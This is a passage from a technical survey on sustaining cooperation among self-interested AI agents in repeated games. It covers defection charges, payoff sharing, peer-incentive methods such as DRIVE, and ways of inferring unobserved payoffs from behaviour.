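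The agent can also misjudge its partner's conduct if it relies on rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the partner loses 2. They then made the partner lose 2/p points with probability p, which kept the average loss at 2. When p was small and the games were short, defectors could exploit the conditional agents, because the harm often hadn't happened yet. Defectors did not exploit an agent that judged actions by their expected consequences, but such an agent needs to see its partner's actions and predict their effects. An agent that relies on rewards can also punish an innocent partner. If a rise in costs cut the trading agent's payoff from honest trade to 2.7, its average would eventually fall below 2.85 and it would punish a partner who had done nothing wrong. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that when an unknown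 factor affects both agents' rewards equally, the agent should compare its reward with its partner's. That requires information about the partner's reward, which a trading firm may not have.

The designer also needs to simulate the game to train the two behaviours and compute the cutoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this requires only the payoffs R and S, but simulating a market with the wrong payoffs would produce the wrong cutoff and perhaps the wrong idea of cooperation.

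### Choosing a learning algorithm for an unknown game

If no adequate simulation exists, the agents have to learn the game after deployment, so each designer chooses a learning algorithm instead of a finished strategy. In *Towards Cooperation in Learning Games* (2020), Clifton and Riché treat this choice as a game between the principals, the people or firms the agents act for. Each principal's payoff is what its algorithm earns for it while learning and playing. A pair of algorithms is in equilibrium if neither principal could do better by deploying a different one.

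Clifton and Riché propose a learning version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. Both agents learn to maximise an agreed measure of joint welfare, and each punishes the other for any departure it detects. The principals can deploy the agents without knowing T or P, but they must agree on the measure of welfare, which is easy in a symmetric trade and harder if one firm stands to gain much more than the other.

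Detection is also harder than in an ordinary repeated game because an agent that is still learning makes mistakes. A bad shipment in the third week could come from a selfish algorithm or from a cooperative one that hasn't yet learned which goods are acceptable. Punishing too readily would end many honest relationships early, while waiting for clearer evidence gives a selfish algorithm more time to profit. How much evidence to demand therefore depends on both unknowns, the other side's discount factor and what cheating earns while the agents wait.

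## Changing the reward so that cooperation pays

The strategies described so far don't reduce the temptation to cheat. A designer who writes the reward function can reduce it by having the agent act on payoffs that differ from those in the firm's accounts. The designer still doesn't know δ, T or P, so the change has to be large enough to work for their worst plausible values.

### A charge for defecting

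The simplest change is to subtract an amount x from the agent's reward in every round in which it defects. The agent then acts on T−x and P−x, while R and S stay the same. With these payoffs, the condition for grim trigger becomes

δ ≥ (T−x−R)/(T−P)

The denominator is the same as before because the charge lowers T and P equally. Solving for x gives the smallest sufficient charge:

x ≥ (1−δ)T + δP − R

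The right-hand side rises with T and P and falls with δ, so the designer needs to check only the highest plausible T and P and the lowest plausible δ. Suppose R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, and the designer is confident that T is at most 5.5 and that δ is at least 0.4. The charge must then be at least 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 1 − 3 = 0.7. If P could be as high as 2, the charge must be at least 1.1.

With T = 5.5 and δ = 0.4, a charge of 0.7 is just enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, but trained agents need a larger one. At 0.7 the basin of always defecting is still 1, and Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated little unless the basin was below about 0.2. A charge of about 0.91 lowers the basin to 0.2.

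At x = 2.5, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets at most 5.5 − 2.5 = 3, which is no more than it gets from cooperating. If its partner defects, it gets −1.5 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. Cooperating is therefore a dominant choice, meaning it is at least as good as defecting whatever the partner does. In general, this requires x to be at least the larger of T−R and P−S, and any x above that makes cooperation strictly better.

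This charge does not depend on the discount factor δ. An agent with it cooperates even if it gives next week no weight, knows that this week is the last, or expects its partner to cheat. The designer needs only an upper bound on T−R and P−S, which is often easier to find than δ because a firm can't save more by making bad goods than the whole cost of making good ones. However, the charge is more than three times as large as the one needed when δ is known.

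Charging an agent for defection also requires someone to detect it. In a training simulation the designer sees every action, but in real trade the charge may depend on an inspection. If inspectors catch 80% of bad shipments and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, cheating raises the expected charge by only 0.7x, so the designer has to set x at 1 to get the same effect as a charge of 0.7 under perfect detection.

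### A weight on the partner's payoff

The designer can instead make the agent's reward depend on what its partner receives:

reward = (1−w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

(An objective of own profit plus 0.3 times the partner's leads to the same choices as w = 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23.) The weight leaves R and P unchanged, because both agents receive the same amount in those cases. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets (1−w)T + wS, and one that cooperates with a defector gets (1−w)S + wT. With grim trigger, the threshold becomes

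δ ≥ ((1−w)T + wS − R) / ((1−w)T + wS − P)

For the trading agents with T = 5, a weight of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43.

| w | Reward for defecting on a cooperator | Reward for cooperating with a defector | Lowest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

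At w = 0.4, cooperation is dominant. Between 0.2 and 0.4, an agent whose partner defects gets more than 1 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium of the stage game. Grim trigger's threat to defect forever is therefore not credible, and the formula above no longer applies.

The agents can instead threaten that, after a defection, the offender will cooperate forever while its partner defects. This threat is credible because neither agent gains by deviating from it. It resembles the selective punishment of Chassang and Takahashi. At w = 0.3, the offender gets 3.5 once and 1.5 in each later round, so the threshold is (3.5−3)/(3.5−1.5) = 0.25. The grim trigger formula would give 0.2. The same complication arises with a defection charge between P−S and T−R.

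A moderate weight can also create a new failure, an equilibrium in which one agent cooperates every week while the other defects. No offence is needed to start it. The firm whose agent defects earns 5 a week and the other earns nothing. Their joint total of 5 is less than the 6 from mutual cooperation but more than the 2 from mutual defection.

If T may be as high as 5.5 and δ as low as 0.4, a weight of about 0.27 makes cooperation an equilibrium and one of about 0.45 makes it dominant. With a weight of 0.5, the designer needs to know even less, because the agent maximises the joint total and so cooperates whenever cooperating raises it. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always raises the total if T+S lies between 2P and 2R. The trading agents meet this condition as long as T is below 6. If T were 7, cheating a cooperating partner would raise the joint total, so an agent with equal weights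 would cheat.

### Sharing the money itself

A weight changes what the agent maximises without moving any money between the firms. The firms could also sign a contract to pass each other a fixed share of their profits. Even agents that maximise only their own firm's money would then face the payoffs in the table. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep if cooperation is to be dominant. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, each can keep up to three quarters. The trading agents have a greater temptation to defect, so they can keep only 60%, which corresponds to w = 0.4.

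The firms have to agree to the contract only once, before the first trade, and nobody has to detect or punish a bad shipment. The contract also works when the number of rounds is finite and known. Willis and colleagues use backward induction to show that the share is the same for one round as for any fixed number. But the contract has to be binding, and it assumes that both players value the money equally. The trading firms would also have to report their profits honestly, since a firm that hides income pays less to its partner.

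With more than two players, the share of its reward that each can keep depends on who affects whom. In one of Willis and colleagues' three-player games, each player that cooperates gives up 1 and creates a benefit of 3, split equally between the other two. Each player can then keep 60% of its reward. In another version, the players form a circle and the whole benefit goes to the next player. Each can then keep 75%, provided that it gives the other 25% to the player whose choice affects it. With ten players, each can keep only 25% when everyone affects everyone, but still 75% in the circle.

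Willis and colleagues use linear programming to find the smallest transfers in an arbitrary game. Their algorithm maximises the smallest share that any player keeps, on the condition that no player gains by defecting, whatever the others do. It requires known payoffs, but a designer who has only ranges could impose the condition at both ends of every range, which is enough because the condition is linear in the payoffs. However, the number of conditions grows quickly with the number of players. When payoffs are known, there are 12 conditions for three players and 5,120 for ten.

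Sharing rewards can seem unfair when firms are unequal. Willis and colleagues triple one player's payoffs, so that mutual cooperation gives it 9 and its partner 3. For cooperation to be dominant, each player can keep only half of its reward. If the other half goes to the other player, both end up with 6, and the larger player might object. Instead, a neutral third party could receive the part of the transfer that isn't needed for the incentive and return it to players that cooperated. The players would then end up with 8 and 4.

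### Partners that do not return the favour

A contract binds both firms, but a designer who changes a reward function usually controls only one agent. An agent with w = 0.4 has no reason to answer defection with defection. If its partner's designer left w at zero, the partner can ship bad goods every week and earn 5, while the prosocial agent's firm earns nothing. If both agents were selfish, each firm would earn at least 1. Further training won't correct this, because the prosocial agent's reward for continuing to cooperate is 0.4 × 5 = 2 a week, twice what it would get from mutual defection. An agent with a defection charge of 2.5 is just as easy to exploit.

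A bound on payoffs can therefore replace knowledge of δ only if both agents have the incentive, as when one marketplace operator sets everyone's rewards. A designer acting alone does better with a smaller change that leaves the agent willing to retaliate. For the trading agents with T = 5, this means a w below 0.2 or an x below 1. If T = 5.5 and both discount factors are uniform between 0.4 and 0.9 and known to both agents, a charge of 0.7 on just one agent still raises the chance that both are patient enough from 0.47 to 0.69.

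The limit on x is P−S, so the designer now also needs a lower bound on P. Suppose P could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2. The charge must be at least 1.1 to support cooperation if P is 2, but below 0.5 to preserve retaliation if P is 0.5, so no fixed charge can do both.

The designer could avoid this conflict by making the weight conditional, setting w slightly above 0.4 after weeks when the partner cooperated and to zero after weeks when it defected. An agent that looked only at the current round would then play tit-for-tat, and a persistent defector could exploit it only once. But the partner's discount factor matters again. A selfish partner that cheats once and then returns to good shipments gains 2 this week and loses 3 next week, so it stays honest only if its δ is at least 2/3.

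Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, build a conditional reward for agents that are still learning. Their agents, called Reciprocators, estimate how much each of the partner's actions raised or lowered their own expected return, compared with what the partner usually does. They keep a running balance of these effects, minus their own effects on the partner. The extra reward in each round is

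balance so far × effect of the agent's action on the partner

If the partner has done net harm of 1.5, the balance is −1.5. An action that then lowers the partner's payoff by 2 earns the agent a bonus of (−1.5) × (−2) = 3. If the partner has given net help, the balance is positive and the agent gets a bonus for helping.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth about −1 and mutual defection about −2, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When an ordinary learner faced a Reciprocator, it averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. Zhou and colleagues also tested both against MFOS, a method that trains an agent over many runs to steer its opponent's learning. Against MFOS, the ordinary learner scored −1.88, while the Reciprocator scored −1.06, close to the value of full cooperation.

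These results come from exact calculations of the game's value. When the agents learned from sampled play, the Reciprocator's cooperation rate went up and down. As the partner's behaviour became predictable, its actions no longer differed from the baseline, so the bonus faded. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the partner, until the partner's defections restored the bonus. Zhou and colleagues also chose by hand how much weight to give the bonus relative to the game's own reward. That choice depends on the size of the payoffs, because under the formula, multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the bonus by a hundred.

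### Payoffs of unknown or changing size

A defection charge depends on scale as well. If every payoff is ten times larger than the designer assumed, a charge of 0.7 lowers the threshold only from 0.56 to 0.54. If every payoff is ten times smaller, the same charge makes cooperation dominant and leaves the agent open to exploitation. A weight w doesn't have this problem, because multiplying every payoff by the same number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the required weight unchanged. (This holds for agents that maximise reward. Han and colleagues' language models played differently when only the scale changed.)

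The designer could tie the charge to R, which is easy to observe. A charge of 0.83 × R would equal the 2.5 needed when R is 3, and would scale with the payoffs if they all changed by the same proportion. But if higher costs took 1 off every payoff, R would fall to 2 and the charge to 1.67, while the temptation would still be as high as 2.5.

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), an early paper on setting incentives for learning agents, adds a planning agent that is itself a learner. The planner watches two players and hands out rewards and penalties to raise their combined payoff. These payments affect the combined payoff only by changing what the players learn, so the planner predicts each player's next learning step and adjusts its payments to push that step towards cooperation.

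The players repeatedly played a single-round prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and each began by cooperating a quarter of the time. After 4,000 games, the probability of mutual cooperation was 98.7% with the planner and 0.004% without it. The planner first learned to reward cooperation, which required few rewards while cooperation was rare. Once the players mostly cooperated, few penalties for defection were needed, and the total rewards and penalties the planner issued shrank towards zero.

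The players still needed the incentive. When Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and let the players keep learning for another 4,000 games, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48%. The payments had become small because the players rarely incurred a penalty. A defection charge likewise takes nothing from an agent while it cooperates, but the charge has to remain in force.

The planner also benefited from exact information about how behaviour affected the payoffs. When it had to estimate this from play, as a designer who doesn't know T and P would, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3% and varied widely between runs, and payments per round were more than four times as high.

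### Exchanging reward differences

Agents can also reward each other without a planner, which is called peer incentivisation. In one such method, MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. Two cooperating agents each gain two tokens' worth of reward, while a lone defector loses one token's worth and its victim gains one. Cooperation is dominant if the token is worth at least the larger of P−S and (T−R)/3. The right token value therefore depends on the payoffs, as the right fixed charge does.

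Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, replace the fixed amount with one that the agents calculate from their own rewards. They call the method DRIVE. After each round it has three steps:

1. An agent compares the round's outcome with what it had expected. If the outcome was at least as good, it sends its reward to its partner as a request.
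2. The partner subtracts that reward from its own average reward in the current stretch of training, and sends the difference back as a response.
3. The agent that made the request adds the response to its reward, and the agent that sent the response subtracts it.

Each agent then learns from

shaped reward = own reward + response received − response sent

Suppose agent A has been cheating agent B for some time. A gets 5 and sends a request. B's average is 0, so its response is 0 − 5 = −5. A's shaped reward is 5 − 5 = 0 and B's is 0 + 5 = 5, so the two have swapped T and S. If both agents keep cooperating, the responses are 3 − 3 = 0 and nothing changes, and mutual defection is likewise unaffected. (In the extended abstract, Altmann and colleagues print the formula with the signs reversed, which would reward the defector.)

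The agents therefore act on this table:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R | T |
| Agent defects | S | P |

If each agent is rewarded with the other player's payoff, cooperation is dominant in every prisoner's dilemma, because R exceeds S and T exceeds P. The designer doesn't need to know δ or the size of any payoff. Multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies the rewards by ten, so cooperation remains dominant.

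The full swap applies only to sustained cheating. A defector that sends a request and receives none ends up with its partner's average reward. If A defects once after nine rounds of cooperation, B's average is 2.7, so A gets 2.7 instead of the 3 it would have received by cooperating. This small loss grows as the cheating continues. Altmann and colleagues use the average so that one unlucky round doesn't trigger a large transfer.

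The experiments compared DRIVE with MATE and with LIO, in which agents learn how much reward to give each other for each action. The test games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and an apple-harvesting game with twelve. Each method was run 20 times, and the rewards changed during training in four ways. In the first three, the factor multiplying the rewards rose steadily from 1 to 5, rose in steps from 10, or decayed to about 0.02. In the fourth, a wave repeatedly brought the rewards close to zero.

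With fixed rewards, DRIVE and MATE agents cooperated about equally well in the larger games. The first three kinds of change had no significant effect on DRIVE agents, and the wave caused only brief dips in their cooperation. LIO agents maintained cooperation in the four-agent coin game but cooperated much less in the others. MATE agents maintained cooperation only under the steady rise in the harvesting game, and in some cases they did worse than agents with no incentives.

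The comparison somewhat disadvantages MATE. Altmann and colleagues set its token to 1, the smallest sufficient value in the prisoner's dilemma they used, so any growth in the rewards made the token too small. A token of 5 would have met the condition throughout the steady rise. But MATE also failed when the rewards decayed, even though the formula implies that a token of 1 was then more than large enough. A large fixed incentive is therefore not a reliable substitute for one that adjusts.

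DRIVE has two important weaknesses for the trading firms. First, it compares the agents' rewards directly, so the rewards have to be of similar size. Suppose that A's payoffs are three times B's. When both cooperate, A gets 9 and B gets 3. Each gets a reward as good as it expected, so each sends a request. A receives a response of 3 − 9 = −6 and sends one of 9 − 3 = 6, so its shaped reward is 9 − 6 − 6 = −3. If A defects on B instead, its shaped reward is B's average reward, which is never below 0, so DRIVE would train the larger firm's agent to defect. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes similar agents.

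The second weakness is that DRIVE depends on truthful exchange. A defector that sends no request keeps T, and its victim is left with S. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence gives no stable advantage because a silent agent forgoes the benefits of the exchange. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, though, those benefits are zero because two cooperators send each other responses of zero. An agent could also understate its reward. If A gets 5 but reports 0, the response is zero and A keeps all 5. False responses can also penalise an honest partner, and Altmann and colleagues list them as a limitation. If no agent follows the protocol, they all face the original dilemma again.

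DRIVE also requires each agent to adjust its own reward, and an agent's designer could leave that step out. It therefore suits a developer who trains all the agents, or a marketplace that can inspect their software. Two competing firms would have to reveal their profits to each other after every trade, and they would need some way to verify those reports.

### When cooperation may not pay at all

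All these methods assume the designer knows which action is cooperative and that both sides gain from it. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, study agents that can't be sure of this. Two players each have 4 coins and choose whether to put them into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor and splits it equally. At a factor of 1.5 this is a prisoner's dilemma, at 3.5 each player does best by contributing, and at 0.5 contributing makes both worse off.

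The agents saw the factor exactly in one condition and with random errors (a standard deviation of 2) in another. They could not see their partner's past moves, so threats of punishment had no effect. Orzan and colleagues also tried adding a reward equal to what the agent would earn by playing against itself, which made up 90% of the total reward. The table shows how often the agents contributed.

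| Factor | Exact factor | Noisy factor | Noisy factor, added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 45% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 78% |

Noise reduced contributions even at a factor of 3.5, where no dilemma exists. The added reward restored much of the lost cooperation, but it also more than tripled contributions at a factor of 0.5, where two contributors get 2 coins each instead of 4. Orzan and colleagues found a similar side effect when they added reputations and agents that followed a fixed rule for when to contribute.

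Charging agents for defecting has the same fault. At a factor of 0.5, contributing costs an agent 3 coins and gives its partner 1, so a charge of more than 3 for withholding would make both agents contribute and halve their payoffs. An agent that gives equal weight to both payoffs would withhold, because contributing lowers the total by 2. At a factor of 1.5, contributing costs it 1 and gives its partner 3, so the same agent would contribute. It still has to estimate the factor, but mistakes are most likely at factors close to 1, where they do the least harm because contributing hardly changes the total.

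## Inferring defection payoffs from observed play

A designer sets a defection charge from the highest plausible T and P, so a more precise estimate of either would allow a smaller charge. A record of honest trade contains no direct data on T or P. Economists call these off-path payoffs here, because an agent would receive them only by leaving the path of play that the strategies produce. The agents' choices still depend on these payoffs, so an analyst can learn something about them from behaviour.

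### What lasting cooperation implies

If the agents act in their own interest and keep cooperating, cooperation must be worth at least as much to them as cheating. Solving the grim trigger condition for T gives the largest T that is compatible with their honesty:

T ≤ (R−δP)/(1−δ)

With R = 3 and P = 1, the bound is 5 if δ is 0.5 and 6 if δ is 0.6. The table gives the bound for other values, with R still at 3.

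| δ | P = 0.5 | P = 1 | P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6.75 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 25.5 | 21 | 12 |
| 0.998 | 1,250 | 1,001 | 502 |

An error in δ therefore becomes an error in T, and a much larger one as δ approaches 1. If the agents discount only at their firms' interest rate, about 0.998 a week, years of honest trade are compatible with a T of a thousand. A safe upper bound on T requires the highest plausible δ and the lowest plausible P. (A sufficient defection charge requires the opposite, the lowest δ and the highest P.)

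The bound also assumes that the agents cooperate because doing so gives them a higher payoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in every choice when Zheng and colleagues set the continuation probability to 0. At δ = 0 the formula gives T ≤ R, but in that experiment T was 100 and R was 65.

The bound is useful only when conditions change, because under current conditions it just restates that δ is at least δ*. Suppose the continuation probability has been 0.6 and is about to fall to 0.5. Past honesty shows that T is at most 6, but cooperation will now require a T of at most 5. An agent with T = 5.5 would have been honest at 0.6 but would have a reason to cheat at 0.5. Observed defection doesn't give a lower bound on T, because always defecting is an equilibrium whatever T is.

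### What complete data would reveal

Lee and Stewart (2016), in *Identification of payoffs in repeated games*, consider an analyst who knows a player's best response correspondence, meaning which strategies are best against each strategy its partner might use. This reveals little about payoffs if the game is played only once. In a single prisoner's dilemma, for example, the best response is always to defect, so the analyst learns that T exceeds R and P exceeds S, but not by how much.

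In a repeated game where players see each other's actions, Lee and Stewart prove that the correspondence determines the payoffs up to a positive affine transformation, so only the unit and the zero point remain unknown. The result requires a weak condition on the game, enough repetitions and sufficiently patient players. The unit and the zero point don't affect δ*, so a designer can calculate this threshold without them. To set a charge in euros, the designer also needs the unit, which can be calculated from any known difference between two payoffs.

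An example shows why repetition helps. Suppose a partner punishes a bad shipment with probability q, by shipping bad goods for the next two weeks whatever the agent does meanwhile, and otherwise ignores it. Cheating pays if

T − R > q(δ+δ²)(R−P)

When punishment lasts two weeks, a trading agent with δ = 0.9 and the usual payoffs cheats if q is below 0.585 and is honest if q is above it. When punishment lasts three weeks, the agent switches at 0.410. An analyst who knows both switching points can find δ, because the first divided by the second equals (1+δ+δ²)/(1+δ), which gives δ = 0.9. That value and either switching point then give (T−R)/(R−P) = 1 and δ* = 0.5. Ordinary trading records contain neither switching point, because real partners don't vary their punishments to help an analyst find them.

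### What action frequencies reveal

Abito and Chen (2021), in *How much can we identify from repeated games?*, require much less. Their analyst knows only how often each combination of actions occurs, and assumes only that the players are in a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that their strategies form an equilibrium after every possible history. The identified set they look for contains all the payoffs and discount factors consistent with the data, and more data of the same kind can't narrow it.

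In their prisoner's dilemma T is 2, P is 0 and S is −1, while R and δ are unknown. R lies between 0.5 and 2. Suppose the analyst sees both players cooperate. Each must then prefer cooperating to cheating in that round, given what it expects to follow. With later payoffs expressed as an average per round, the condition is

(1−δ)R + δ × (average after cooperating) ≥ (1−δ)2 + δ × (average after cheating)

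The analyst doesn't know which equilibrium the players are in, so neither average is known. Abito and Chen replace them with the most favourable values possible. A player can always secure 0 by defecting, so the average after cheating is at least 0. The average after cooperating is highest when the partner is left with just 0, and mixing mutual cooperation with one-sided defection in the right proportion gives the player 3R/(1+R). Substituting these values and dividing by 1−δ gives

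R − 2 + δ/(1−δ) × 3R/(1+R) ≥ 0

At δ = 0.5, this reduces to R² + 2R − 2 ≥ 0, so R is at least √3 − 1, or about 0.7321. If δ is also unknown, the analyst gets a region of possible (R, δ) pairs. The minimum R is higher when δ is low, since an impatient player cooperates only if the payoff from cooperation is high.

If one player sometimes cooperates while the other defects, δ must be at least 1/3, because the exploited player loses 1 in that round and, at a lower δ, can't make up for it with later payoffs that average at most 2. Mutual defection adds no restriction.

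Abito and Chen acknowledge that their set is wider than necessary. The average most favourable to one player leaves the partner with 0, so the players can't both receive it, yet both must be willing to cooperate. At δ = 0.5, each must expect at least 2−R more from cooperating than from cheating. Together they can get at most 2R, so R must be at least 1, as the formula for δ* also gives. The extra width matters more when T is the unknown. For the trading agents at δ = 0.5, the same substitution puts no upper limit on T, whereas the grim trigger bound limits it to 5. A designer who sees steady cooperation should therefore use the simpler grim trigger bound.

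The exact frequencies don't narrow the set either. Mutual cooperation in 10% of rounds gives the same set as mutual cooperation in 90%, because the data could come from any mix of equilibria. Narrowing the set requires variation in something that changes the incentives. Abito (2015), in an earlier draft of *How much can we identify from repeated games?*, shows this with a game where T is 10 and P is 0. Even if the analyst knows that the players use grim trigger and that δ is 0.7, steady cooperation shows only that R is between 3 and 5. But if pairs with a δ above 0.6 always cooperate and pairs below 0.6 never do, R must be 10 × (1−0.6) = 4.

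A marketplace operator could look for the same kind of break across trading relationships with different continuation probabilities. If agents began to trade honestly at a continuation probability of 0.6, with R = 3 and P = 1, T would be 6. However, the calculation fails if agents don't cooperate when they could. Kasberger and colleagues found that Q-learners that explored heavily mostly cooperated only when δ was above 0.9, with R = 40 and P = 25. An analyst who took 0.9 for δ* would calculate a T of 175, but the true value was 50.

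*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) covers games in which players' actions change the conditions they face later, such as stock levels. An observed choice in these games reflects both current profit and the value of future conditions. If the discount factor is known, identifying the payoffs depends on whether the analyst has seen enough different environments for the resulting equations to have a single solution.

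### Testing copies of an agent

The two approaches require different data because Lee and Stewart's analyst must know what a player would do against strategies that its partner never uses. Abito and Chen consider this information unlikely to be observable, so they rely on frequencies, which give a set of values instead of exact ones. Their view is reasonable for firms run by people, but the designer of an AI agent can copy it and run the copies against programmed partners, including the one that punishes with probability q. The designer might then find switching points that do not appear in any trading record. This is an inference from the two results, and neither paper tests it on AI agents.

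This inference could fail in several ways. The agent has to learn or be told how the partner punishes, and Ye and colleagues found that changing only the layout of such a description can change a language model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. The agent must also respond optimally, which the Q-learners often failed to do. No finite set of tests covers every strategy, although in the prisoner's dilemma a few well-chosen tests would cover many of them.

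A simulation also can't show what a bad shipment earns in the market. If the simulator reports a profit of 5 after each bad shipment, the designer chose that number. The tests can show how the agent values a bad shipment, including any weight on the partner's losses or reluctance to cheat that the designer didn't intend. The designer needs this information to predict the agent's behaviour, but the firm's actual T has to come from another source.

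### How mistakes reveal payoffs

An agent that always takes its best action shows which action is better but not by how much. Most methods for learning payoffs therefore assume some noise. In a quantal response equilibrium, agents choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and each responds in this way to the others' actual behaviour. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected total payoff and β measures precision. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its mistakes become rarer. For two actions this gives

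log(probability of cooperating / probability of defecting) = β × (Q of cooperating − Q of defecting)

The frequency of a mistake therefore measures its cost. Suppose a trading agent with δ = 0.9 ships bad goods in 3 of 52 weeks in which its partner was cooperating, and the partner always punishes for two weeks. The left-hand side is log(49/3) = 2.79. If β is 2, cheating costs the agent 1.40 overall. The punishment costs (0.9+0.81) × (3−1) = 3.42, so the immediate gain is 3.42 − 1.40 = 2.02, and T is about 5. (This ignores the effect of later mistakes, which is small here.)

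The estimate of T depends heavily on the assumed β and δ. With β = 1 the same three shipments imply a T of about 3.6, and with β = 2 but δ = 0.8 they imply about 4.5. (Wrong discount factors cause similar errors with a single agent.) Three mistakes in 52 weeks are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%, or a T from about 4.2 to 5.6. If an agent never makes a mistake, we can't estimate T and have only the bound from lasting cooperation.

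### Small temptation or concern for the partner

An agent may cooperate because defecting earns little or because its objective gives weight to its partner's payoff. The calculation so far assumes the first. Suppose the agent values its partner's payoff at 0.3 times its own. Defecting against a cooperating partner raises the agent's payoff by 2 and lowers the partner's by 3, so the agent values the change at 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.1. An analyst who assumed the agent was selfish would take 1.1 as its immediate gain in payoff and estimate T at 4.1 instead of 5.

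*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) shows how to separate an agent's altruism from its intrinsic rewards by observing it with different partners. Suppose cheating is worth 1.1 to an agent when the partner loses 3 from bad goods, and 1.7 when the partner loses 1. The value rises by 0.6 when the loss falls by 2, so the weight the agent puts on the partner's loss must be 0.6/2 = 0.3, and its own gain from cheating is 1.7 + 0.3 = 2. This example treats the partners' losses as known, but Villin and Dimitrakakis infer them as well.

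Each agent in their model values its own reward plus a fixed weight times the average reward of the others. They assume that the agents know each other's rewards, that the weight doesn't depend on the partner, and that an agent's own reward depends only on its action and the current state. (For the trading agents, the state would have to include the goods just received.) They take the discount factor as given. The analyst can recover the weights exactly, and the rewards up to a constant, if the agents are in quantal response equilibrium, the analyst sees each of them in two groups, and a rank condition holds. The rank condition roughly means that the two groups must create sufficiently different conditions for the agent. With a single group, the rewards remain ambiguous even if the analyst knows the weights.

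Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and four available agents. Their preferred method first estimates the agents' behaviour and then looks for rewards under which that behaviour is nearly optimal. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, its error in the weights was 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with one. The other method, which calculates the equilibrium directly, had errors of 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one, so using a single group increased its error less in these games.

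They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial cooks, two of whom worked each shift. The preferred method inferred the cooks' rewards from their behaviour well enough to build an AI partner with any chosen degree of altruism. With an existing method, MAMQL, making the AI partner more altruistic by MAMQL's estimate didn't help the cook in the human role, and sometimes made that cook worse off. A designer who misreads a partner's payoffs could similarly make an agent give weight to the wrong thing. The simulated agents in all these tests were in quantal response equilibrium, so the results don't show how well the methods would work on agents that behave differently.

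### Choosing what to show the agent

Noise helps only if the agents face varied enough choices. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derive the condition for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume a quantal response equilibrium with a known β and payoffs that are a weighted sum of known features, such as price or delivery time. Only the weights are unknown. If the players have m and n actions, their choice frequencies give m+n−2 equations, so the analyst can recover at most that many weights, and only if the equations are independent. Otherwise the method estimates a set of possible weights, and the error in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

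Liao and colleagues extend the method to games that unfold over several steps and report that it recovered rewards accurately in numerical experiments. The method doesn't apply to the trading agents, because they gain jointly from cooperation. But its error bound grows as the least-used action becomes rarer, and the same difficulty carries over to the trading agents, whose least-used action in a successful relationship is defection.

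In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) let the observer change the conditions. The observer is a leader that commits to a policy, and a follower with unknown rewards responds noisily. They again assume that β is known and that the rewards are a weighted sum of known features. They prove that if the leader never changes its policy, even unlimited data may not be enough for it to choose well later.

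A single-round version of the trade shows why. If the leader cooperates with probability μ, the follower's expected gain from defecting is

μ(T−R) + (1−μ)(P−S)

At μ = 0.5, the trading agents' expected gain from defecting is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. A follower with T−R = 1 and P−S = 2 would behave identically at this μ, but would gain half as much by defecting against a leader that always cooperated. Testing a second value of μ distinguishes the two. Even then, the leader learns nothing about R−P, because the follower's choice can't affect what the leader does in that round. Calculating δ* requires R−P, so single-round tests are enough only if the designer already knows R and S.

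Bergerault and colleagues aim to estimate the reward well enough for the leader to act on, rather than recover it exactly. They measure an estimate's quality by how much the leader loses when it plans with the estimate instead of the true reward. Their algorithm starts with a set of exploratory policies, then repeatedly picks the policy whose response should be most informative. After K observations, the expected loss is roughly proportional to 1/√K, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general. The guarantee may require a very long exploratory phase, because the length of that phase grows exponentially with β and the possible size of the rewards.

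They tested the algorithm on a simulated wildlife reserve, where rangers choose patrols and infer from poachers' responses what they want. It matched or beat all the alternatives, including methods that learned from an equilibrium supplied in advance. The theory and tests cover only games without a changing state, and the follower responds to each policy without considering later rounds. The paper leaves dynamic games open, so it doesn't cover a trading agent that cooperates today to protect next month's trade.

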